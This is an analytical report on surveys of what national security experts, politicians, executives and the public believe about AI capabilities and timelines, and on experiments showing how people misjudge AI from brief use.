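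The other source is a model built by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Its published forecasts are the judgements of three people and assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. IST's respondents made no such assumption, and many of them work on the policies that might cause a slowdown. The group also uses different milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two forecasters' medians, mid-2028 and mid-2030, for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group defines AGI as a harder milestone, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

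The comparison also leaves out LEAP, whose experts gave a median of 2050 in a survey that overlapped with IST's. The two questions differ on almost every point:

| | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability required | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks |
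| Cost limit | None | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Availability | Not specified | On sale commercially |
| Who decides it has happened | Not specified | A majority of LEAP panelists |
| Condition | None | It happens before 2100 (median chance 80%) |
| Respondents | 111 US national security practitioners and specialists | Computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy researchers |
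| Dates of survey | April 30 to July 15, 2026 | April 20 to May 11, 2026 |
| Median year | 2032 | 2050 |

Most of these differences make LEAP's date later. A system that matched an ordinary professional in every field would meet IST's definition but not LEAP's. The same is true of a brilliant system that was too expensive or that a company kept to itself. LEAP's date also requires most of a panel to agree, which may take years among people who disagree about AI. The condition, however, makes the date earlier, since without it LEAP's experts reach even odds only in the late 2050s.

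Nobody knows how much of the 18-year gap comes from the wording, because nobody has asked the same people both questions. Staff of the Forecasting Research Institute advised on the IST questionnaire and co-wrote the report, so the questionnaire could have used the LEAP wording for one question, which would have settled this.

Four-fifths of the IST respondents thought AGI-like systems were at least as likely as not by 2035, while the median LEAP expert put the chance of AGI, as LEAP defines it, at about 20% by 2039. LEAP's experts might also say the early 2030s if asked about merely human-level ability. Still, these practitioners probably expect faster progress than the technical experts do, and they clearly don't expect slower progress. They may be right, since LEAP's experts have often guessed too low.

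Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also think the supposed match with forecasters reflects a leap in capability so large that different groups can all see it. A simpler explanation is that people who work on AI policy read forecasts about AI. If the respondents took their dates partly from Metaculus or the AI Futures Project, their agreement with forecasters adds little evidence about when AGI will come.

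### Foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts to predict the state of AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expected the ability to build frontier models to remain with a few actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

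Brandt and Segal trace this split to two views of the technology. If better models keep requiring more data and computing power, only the richest companies and states will be able to build them. If new algorithms or chips make frontier models small and cheap, many others will be able to build them too. This explanation is plausible, but a person could also expect the technology to spread because spies steal it or companies give it away. If Brandt and Segal are right, a large part of the foreign policy profession is basing its expectations for 2035 on its answer to a technical question outside its expertise.

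The experts agreed far more about government. Over 80% expected the rules for AI to be fragmented, only 5% thought domestic regulators and courts would keep up, and more than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Almost 70% expected the frontier AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. IST's respondents were similarly pessimistic about institutions. When asked for the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, the most common answer. We can't infer from these answers what the CFR experts think a model can do today or when they expect AGI, since someone can believe that regulators will fall behind even if AI progresses slowly.

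### Members of Congress

In January 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong spent a few hundred dollars trying to find out what every member of the US Congress thinks about AGI. According to *What Washington Says About AGI*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them on how seriously the member takes AGI, how much the member worries about risks to humanity's survival, and how much competition with China dominates the member's view of AI.

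Roughly 20 members of Congress, about 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously. The published list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. They share little beyond the belief that AGI matters. Seven, six of them Republicans, talk about it mainly or only as a race with China, while most of those who worry about human survival are Democrats. Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

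The scores are rough. Each is an average of the numbers GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their likelihood, so a member it was equally likely to rate 90 or 30 would get 60. A middling score can therefore reflect uncertainty in the model's rating rather than a middling view held by the member. The contributor spot-checked some scores and cross-referenced many of the quotations, and found few errors, but one member's inclusion is based on very few public remarks. Members also didn't have to say much to stand out. The contributor was impressed that Representative Ted Lieu had said in July 2025 that "we are now entering the era of AI agents", although this was a common statement in the industry by then.

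A larger problem is that public statements can differ from private beliefs. One commenter who works in policy warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, since every bill has some flaw to object to. A politician might also invoke AGI to win support for a tougher line on China without having thought much about the technology. Others may expect AGI soon but keep quiet because their voters care about other things. The count of 20 could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many members believe AGI is coming.

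Senator Elissa Slotkin's case shows that a score can be a poor guide to what a politician will do. Slotkin was coded as taking AGI seriously but worrying mostly about losing a race to China. In March 2026 she introduced a bill to restrict the US military's use of AI in lethal force, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. The score may well have been fair, since the bill isn't about human survival, but a lobbyist who relied on the score probably wouldn't have expected the bill.

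Three of the members with the strongest views on AI safety have technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning at 75. Because these three were picked for their strong views, they can't show that those who know the technology fear it, as the contributor concludes. Testing that conclusion would require looking at every member with a technical background, including any who are relaxed about AI.

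### Local officials and British MPs

Surveys that sample officials at random avoid much of the self-selection in IST's, though people can still decline to answer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used random samples of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 524 officials answered, and a separate sample of 504 answered in 2023.

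These officials were far less sure of themselves than IST's respondents. Just over half said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. When asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, about a quarter answered "don't know" on international conflicts and on the risk of a great-power war. They were more certain about domestic effects, and 83% expected more surveillance.

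The survey covered AI's effects and policies, but not what AI could do or when. That limits what it can show about beliefs in capability, since an official can expect more surveillance without expecting AI to get much better. Responses came from both before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the specific effects that officials expected, but their overall outlook did worsen, as the share expecting AI's impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Officials apparently became more worried about AI, and much more supportive of regulating it, without changing their minds about its specific effects.

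The 2023 figures are dated, because the public had little experience with chatbots then, and local officials may differ from state and federal ones. They are still a useful check on IST's results, because they show that most local officials felt unqualified to make any decisions about AI.

British legislators gave a similar impression in May 2023, when YouGov polled a representative sample of just over 100 members of parliament for Appraise, a network of AI policy and advocacy professionals. The government had just left AI regulation to existing regulators, but only 6% of the MPs thought those regulators had the skills for it (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*). Conservative and Labour members hardly differed.

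Another YouGov poll for Appraise, which Carter describes in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, found that MPs' trust in AI depended heavily on what it was used for, and that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt that they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. If these figures are accurate, at least one MP in five was optimistic about AI without claiming to understand its implications. However, the sample was small enough that each figure could be off by eight to ten percentage points.

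## What business executives believe

Researchers have asked national security officials when they expect AGI, but have mostly asked executives how AI affects sales and staffing at their own firms. The answers therefore show only indirectly what executives think a model can do. In the largest such survey, taken in the winter of 2025–26, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or jobs over the past three years. Most also expected no effect over the next three, but the minority who expected one brought the average forecasts to a 1.4% gain in productivity and a 0.7% cut in jobs.

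### Who answered and what they were asked

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives at almost 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. They added the questions to four existing business surveys, three run by central banks and one by Macquarie University in Australia. In the US and British surveys, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their position and do not pay them. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. The sample is far more representative than the convenience sample of national security practitioners, though nearly two-thirds of the British respondents are finance directors, who probably know more about their firm's accounts than about its software.

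The questions covered AI in general, including machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as large language models, which 41% of the firms used to generate text. An executive's answer may therefore not be about frontier models.

For each effect, executives chose from a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no effect, a smaller fall and a fall of more than 5%. To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues counted large changes as 7.5% and small ones as 2.5%. Productivity here means sales per employee.

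| Average effect of AI (%) | Productivity, past 3 years | Productivity, next 3 years | Jobs, past 3 years | Jobs, next 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executives | 0.24 | 2.25 | −0.09 | −1.19 |
| British executives | 0.29 | 1.86 | −0.14 | −1.36 |
| German executives | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Australian executives | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| All executives | 0.29 | 1.44 | 0.00 | −0.68 |
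| US employees | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

American and British executives expect job cuts of more than 1%, while German and Australian executives expect almost no change. The average forecast doesn't describe any of the four countries well. About 2,500 of the firms are German, and they pull the average strongly towards zero.

It doesn't describe the typical executive either. On productivity, 60% expect no effect, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one, which gives

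$$0.25 \times 2.5\% + 0.12 \times 7.5\% \approx 1.5\%$$

The few executives who expect losses lower the average forecast to a 1.44% gain in sales per employee. The method counts everyone who chose the top answer as expecting a 7.5% gain, so the average can't exceed 7.5%. An executive who expects AI to double sales per employee counts the same as one who expects a 6% gain. If the 12% who chose the top answer had an average gain of 20% in mind, the overall forecast would be about 3%.

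The paper reports that executives use AI at work for an average of 1.5 hours a week. This average includes the 28% who never use it; without them, it is about two hours. The abstract gives the figure straight after the share of executives who are regular users, so readers could mistake it for an average among users only. Of all executives, 41% use AI for up to an hour a week, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. Roughly seven in ten, including the non-users, were therefore forecasting AI's effects while using it themselves for at most an hour a week.

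In Britain, where the researchers had asked the same questions in early 2025, executives' average AI use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week within a year. The productivity gain they forecast rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the job cuts they forecast rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. Using AI more may have raised their expectations, but better models could have raised both their use and their expectations.

### Executives and employees

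Unlike executives, employees expect AI to add jobs. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions about AI's effects to about 3,000 people in the United States in December 2025, and employees expected AI to increase staff numbers at their firms by about 0.5% over three years. The researchers compare this with the 0.7% cut that executives forecast, but that figure covers four countries. American executives expect a 1.2% cut, so the gap between employees and executives in the United States is about 1.6 percentage points rather than 1.1.

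Employees also expect less than half the productivity gain that American executives do. People who think AI will do little for productivity have less reason to expect job cuts, so the two groups' different expectations about jobs may partly reflect different beliefs about what AI can do. But executives also know their own hiring plans. Among a subsample of British firms that expected cuts, about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people, which existing staff might not notice.

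### Why finance chiefs report larger gains

US finance chiefs gave much more favourable answers at about the same time. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 750 of them, mostly through a panel run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. On average, they credited AI with a productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. The American executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported a gain of only 0.24% over three years.

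Most of the difference seems to come from what the researchers meant by productivity. Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker, which a finance chief can take to include better work or faster decisions that have not yet brought in any money. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and staff numbers. Subtracting the percentage change in staff from that in revenue gives the implied gain in revenue per worker, which is close to the measure in the four-country survey. The implied gain was 0.6% for 2025, and the expected gain for 2026 was 1.8%. By this measure, at least three-quarters of the finance chiefs saw no gain in 2025, which is much closer to the 91% of American executives who reported no effect in the four-country survey.

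The mix of firms matters less. Finance and information technology were among the most common industries in the sample, but reweighting the answers to match the US economy only lowered the 2025 gain from 1.8% to 1.7%. Reweighting can't correct the results if executives who are keen on AI were more willing to answer. According to Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026), the response rate was 24% for the main panel and 45% among members who had answered any of its surveys in the previous two years.

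The finance chiefs expected AI to raise revenue per worker by 1.8% in one year, while American executives in the other survey expected 2.25% over three years. Both forecasts could be right only if most of the gain came in the first year. More likely, people who expect a modest benefit choose a small gain whether the question covers one year or three.

### What the forecasts show about capability

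An executive can think highly of AI and still forecast a small effect. The share of labour a firm saves is roughly the share of its work that AI can do, times the share of that work the firm hands over, times the share of time saved on the work handed over. An executive who thinks AI can do half the firm's work, but expects the firm to hand over only a tenth of that and save 30% of the time on it, will forecast a saving of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 1.5%. Another executive who thinks AI can do only a tenth of the work, but expects the firm to hand over half of that with the same 30% time saving, will also forecast 1.5%.

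Of the finance chiefs whose firms had not invested in AI in 2025, 42% said they held back because the technology was too immature, 33% cited uncertainty about its capabilities, and only 7% said they were unimpressed. These non-investors made up about two-fifths of the sample, so roughly one finance chief in six had held back because AI seemed immature. The share of firms investing was expected to rise from 59% to 85% within a year, which means most of the non-investors planned to start. That may not reflect a change of opinion about the technology, because the amounts were often small. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 in 2026, and a few chatbot subscriptions counted as investment.

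The finance chiefs also described, in their own words, the roles and tasks they expected AI to replace or enhance. Baslandze and colleagues found that they leaned most towards replacement for office and administrative work, such as data entry, and more often expected AI to enhance professional, technical and sales jobs. These answers suggest which kinds of work executives think AI can do, but not how well they think AI can do that work.

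Neither survey seems to have included a question about AGI, and no broad sample of executives seems to have been asked when they expect it. Their expectations therefore can't be compared with the dates that LEAP's experts or the national security practitioners gave.

Survey questions about trust measure beliefs about capability only indirectly. Tata Consultancy Services, which sells AI services to businesses, surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries. According to Gadgets Magazine's *Executives Like AI's Productivity Boost, but Few Trust It to Act* (2026), only 10% of enterprises let AI agents carry out decisions without human approval. An executive might think an agent is capable and still require approval because the firm is liable for the agent's mistakes. This caution also doesn't stop firms from using agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) describes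 a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

Executives' general optimism about AI is a poor guide to what they believe it can do. Just Capital's *Wave 2 AI Report* (2026) found that 90% of corporate leaders expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, compared with 66% of the public. The figure for leaders had been 93% in the autumn of 2025, and Just Capital (2026) found 90% again in the summer. Models improved greatly over that period, so the answers probably reflect a settled attitude towards AI more than an estimate of its capabilities.

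### Why executives expect more than they have seen

The executives in *Firm Data on AI* expect productivity gains over the next three years to be about five times those they saw over the last three. This may be wishful thinking, or they may be allowing for the time firms need to adopt a technology or correctly anticipating better models.

There is some evidence of wishful thinking. British executives who expected their own workforce to grow also expected AI to raise productivity more, which is consistent with general optimism. But growing firms may also be better at adopting AI. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity, although layoffs tied to AI announcements did.

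Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts of AI's effects by citing how well executives have predicted their own firms' sales and staffing a year ahead. That record is good, but not as good as the researchers suggest. In their charts, firms that predicted sales growth ten percentage points higher than others grew only about five points faster on average. The sales forecasts were useful but too extreme or very noisy. Executives also get regular feedback on ordinary sales forecasts but have had none yet on three-year forecasts of AI's effects.

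The case for an **adoption lag** is stronger. Baslandze and colleagues' *AI, productivity, and work* compares AI with earlier technologies that required training and reorganisation before they produced gains. The gain in revenue per worker that the finance chiefs forecast for 2026 matches the 1.8% output gain they reported for 2025, which would fit a delay of about a year. But because the 2026 figure is a forecast, the match shows only that they expect such a delay. Spending provides some independent support, since the Atlanta Fed (2026) estimates that firms are raising AI spending per employee by half this year, to about $2,000.

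Danish payroll records show how slowly AI's effects on employment can appear. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. After two years, employment relative to trend was 6% lower at adopters than at non-adopters, and by late 2025 it was 11% lower. The gap appeared only at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff and came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The finance chiefs expected the opposite pattern, with cuts at large firms and modest growth at small ones. Some of the Danish gap may have other causes, since early adopters can differ from other firms in ways that affect later hiring.

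Better models may also bring larger gains, but the surveys don't show whether executives had this in mind. A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percent a year, which would be a cautious forecast for someone who expected AI to keep improving at the pace METR has measured. Wider use of the tools that existed in 2025 could easily produce a gain of that size. Asking executives what gain they would expect if models stopped improving today would help show whether their forecasts depend on better models.

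### Evidence from later in 2026

The three-year forecasts run until about the end of 2028, so it is too early to judge their accuracy. The finance chiefs' forecasts for 2026 can be checked sooner, once the chiefs report on that year.

So far, the wider economy shows little sign of the expected gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work done by June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effects on US productivity and jobs have been small. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though the effect isn't clear in national data.

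Orrell (2026) reports in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500. This counts against the finance chiefs' forecast but doesn't refute it, because revenue per worker might have fallen without AI. The four-country forecast is even harder to test this way, because other changes in the economy could easily hide a gain of half a percent a year.

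Executives' reports have become somewhat more positive. Orrell also summarises an October revision of *Firm Data on AI*, in which executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years and would add 0.6 points a year over the next three. That amounts to a gain of about 0.6% so far, twice the earlier figure, with about 1.8% more expected. Executives now expect about three times the gain they have seen, down from five times. Part of the change may come from a different mix of firms. According to the San Francisco Fed's *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, the researchers had planned to bring in central banks from more countries.

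## How people judge an AI system from using it

Most executives use AI for an hour a week or less, so they see only a small part of what a model can do and have to guess the rest. Experiments suggest that people guess much as they would about a new colleague. They expect a model that handles hard tasks to handle easy ones too, and they take a mistake on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence. Both inferences can be wrong about AI. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

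### Human projection

Human projection is the assumption that tasks hard for people are hard for AI and tasks easy for people are easy for AI. People who can solve calculus problems can nearly always add, for example, and someone making this assumption would expect the same of AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) checked this assumption against 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave the same questions to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It did about as well on questions that most adults got wrong as on those that nearly all of them got right.

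Another 911 people, who were offered a bonus for accuracy, estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly. Their average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right. But they gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, when the true figure was roughly 80% regardless of difficulty.

A separate group made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, which fell from about 85% to 30% as difficulty increased. Difficulty affected people's estimates for ChatGPT about half as much. One explanation is that people only partly project their expectations of humans onto ChatGPT. Another is that they think of ChatGPT as a person who is good at mathematics. Consistent with the second explanation, the 10% of the separate group with the highest opinion of other people gave estimates that fell about as slowly as those for ChatGPT.

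Dreyfuss and Raux also showed people how ChatGPT had done on one other question and asked them to revise an estimate. In their regressions, a success on a question that 87% of adults got wrong raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one that 7% got wrong. Difficulty had a smaller effect when ChatGPT failed. Failing a very easy question lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than failing a very hard one.

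That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, and difficulty for people is sometimes a good guide to difficulty for AI. METR's time horizons, for example, depend on models failing more often at tasks that take people longer. But the two kinds of difficulty still differ. In November 2026, when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the leading models still fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's routine work. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call human projection a mistake in itself. For a person who knows little about a model, knowledge of other people may be the best starting point available.

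### One mistake, one success

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an executive wants to know whether a model can review supplier contracts. A strong model would get 80% of them right, and a weak one 20%. The executive thinks the model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and so expects it to get 50% right. The model then gets an easy sum wrong.

Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the model is strong:

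$$\frac{P(\text{strong} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{weak} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{weak})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{strong})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{weak})}$$

Suppose an executive thinks an AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees it get a simple sum wrong. If a strong professional gets such a sum wrong 1% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, an executive who judges the model by that standard divides the odds that it is strong by 20, and the probability falls from 50% to about 5%. But strong and weak models may both make such mistakes, perhaps 10% and 15% of the time. The odds then fall by only a third, and the probability that the model is strong is still 40%.

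The same thing happens in reverse if the model's first task is a very hard physics problem and it succeeds:

| What the executive sees | Chance of this result if strong | Chance of this result if weak | Chance the model is strong | Expected success on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| Easy sum wrong, judged like a person | 1% | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| Easy sum wrong, judged as AI | 10% | 15% | 40% | 44% |
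| Hard problem right, judged like a person | 50% | 2% | 96% | 78% |
| Hard problem right, judged as AI | 60% | 40% | 60% | 56% |

The executive ends up 21 points too pessimistic after the failure, or 22 points too optimistic after the success. Two executives who each tried the same model once could come away expecting success rates of 23% and 78%. Based on the figures for AI, it would take seven or eight independent failures to justify the pessimism that one failure produced. Repeated failures at arithmetic wouldn't count as independent, since they may all come from one weakness. They would justify not using the model for arithmetic, but they would be a poor reason not to use it for contracts.

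Real users seem to react in this way to strange mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that matches each question to an answer from a stock vetted by people. When the match is wrong, Dewey gives a good answer to a different question. The researchers showed 905 current and expecting parents three helpful exchanges and two useless ones. The useless answers were equally useless in both groups, but half the parents saw mistakes a person might plausibly make, and the other half saw odder ones. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might make the plausible mistake of explaining where to install a car seat, or the odder one of recommending a brand of baby food.

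Confidence in the chatbot Dewey fell 80% more among parents who saw the odder mistakes than among the other parents. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of the parents who saw the odder mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second. These were only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is the stronger evidence. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and the oddness of a mistake was a weak indicator of its quality because Dewey measures the similarity between questions differently from a human reader.

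### Expecting one level of ability

People who think of a model as generally able or generally unable have little reason to use it for some tasks and not others. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people 60 mathematics problems and let them assign each one to a person or an AI system. The AI got 66% right regardless of difficulty, while human solvers got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. Participants then chose who should solve a final batch of easy problems and a final batch of hard ones. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for using only the AI and about 50% for using only people.

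When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 34% of participants used it for everything. When they presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and 73% chose the best policy, compared with 55% for Morgan. Each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier and larger round, the black box also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but not more likely to choose the best policy. The researchers think many participants in that round had misjudged which problems people found hard.

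Human-like wording seems to matter much less when people only read about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave several hundred Americans articles that described AI in either human or more mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on topics such as whether people might lose control of AI or whether it would replace doctors. This doesn't contradict the result with Morgan, because Hou and colleagues measured broad opinions after a single reading, while Morgan's users were deciding which tasks to hand over after seeing dozens of results.

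Other evidence suggests that people expect an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together more than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how well another person or an AI system had done on the same questions. Workers who never learned the real scores expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8.

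Most of the workers saw the real scores after each of 16 sets of questions. They noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates for each topic stayed too close to its overall average. They also kept expecting the AI's scores on different topics to be much more strongly linked than a person's, although the real links were about equally strong. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

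### How a better model can do worse

People's guesses about where a model will succeed affect which tasks they give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe these guesses with what they call the human generalization function:

$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x'$ is a question a person has seen it answer, and $x$ is a question the person hasn't asked yet. The value of $b$, between 0 and 1, is how likely the person now thinks the model is to answer $x$ correctly. Someone who has watched a model solve a physics problem may set $b$ high for a simple arithmetic problem but leave it unchanged for a question about Japanese literature.

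If people give a model only the questions they expect it to get right, its success rate in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of its work that consists of question $x$, and $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On an ordinary benchmark every model faces the same questions, so a model that gets more of them right always scores higher. In use, $h$ depends on the model too, and an impressive model may attract questions that it can't answer.

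Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not basic calculus, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are 100 of each, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong, a success rate of 67%. That is still twice as many correct answers as the first model produces, so the first is more useful only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

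Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from a model's answers. In each, someone saw the model's answer to one question and could then revise their estimate of whether it would answer another correctly. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one.

The researchers then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best. For users who required 99% confidence, it matched them worst, because people became too sure of it. The differences at the 99% level were small, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expectations in this comparison were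 also predicted by a computer model trained on the survey answers, rather than taken directly from people. The result is some evidence that better models can make people overconfident in them, but it is weak evidence of how much harm this does.

### Time saved

People can judge a model's answers correctly and still misjudge how much the model helps them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, and another group did them. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task on average. The actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from chance.

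Their predictions for working alone were about right, at 99 seconds compared with an actual 94, but they expected to need 43 seconds with the chatbot and needed 86. More than half of that time went on writing the prompt. On the easier versions of the tasks, people were slower with the chatbot, taking 70 seconds compared with 60 alone. In terms of the earlier distinction, they misjudged the chatbot's effects rather than its capability, since it can add 27 and 56 but typing the question takes longer than doing the sum.

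Practice didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had just done two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The researchers measured this immediately afterwards, so it may be partly habit, and longer experience might have a different effect. The experiment also used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. A newer model might write better answers, but people would still have to spend time explaining what they want.

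METR's developer trial of early 2025 found a similar gap on much longer and more skilled work. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but according to METR (2026), the 16 developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, so they must have thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time. The confidence interval for the slowdown, from 2% to 39%, excludes zero, so they were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

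The follow-up that began in August 2025 can't show whether the gap between developers' estimates and the true time saving has closed, because it didn't measure the true saving reliably. Developers held back some tasks, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some of the keenest AI users. Some participants worked on other things while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR still thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than they had a year before. An executive who still cites the 19% slowdown as the effect of AI on programmers is probably underestimating the benefit that the developers had overestimated.

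METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that hardly matter, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The survey used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

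### Old models, experience and AI literacy

Many people have never used a frontier model. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that among students at Middlebury College in the United States who used AI, 88% used the free version of ChatGPT and 11% paid for any AI service. Free services often limit access to the most advanced models. Platformer argues that daily users are more likely to pay for the best tools, while others judge AI by whatever basic assistant comes with their email account.

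Using weaker models plausibly leads people to lower estimates of AI capabilities, but the evidence is indirect. In METR's survey, people who used AI more, or who used the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, reported larger gains. Better tools may have raised their opinion of AI, or people who already thought highly of AI may have sought out better tools. No experiment seems to have tested this by giving some officials or executives a free model and others a frontier model, then comparing their beliefs a month later.

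Someone who tries an old model can also be right about the newest ones by luck, if those still have the same weakness. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI's abilities, makes this point about studies that tested outdated models. It also notes that by May 2026 the leading models had settings for longer reasoning and could use outside tools. A minister who only asks the newest model quick questions in a chat window will see little of what it can do when well prompted and equipped.

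More experience with AI tends to make people more positive about it, but not necessarily more accurate in their judgements. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), professionals in several fields said they came to see AI tools more favourably as they used them, especially if their organisation supported it. The paper also warns that people may adopt AI because of mistaken beliefs about what it can do.

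In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in decisions about risk, saving and sharing money. The predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's, and each person's predictions leaned towards his or her own choices. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. These decisions have no right answer, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people judge capability.

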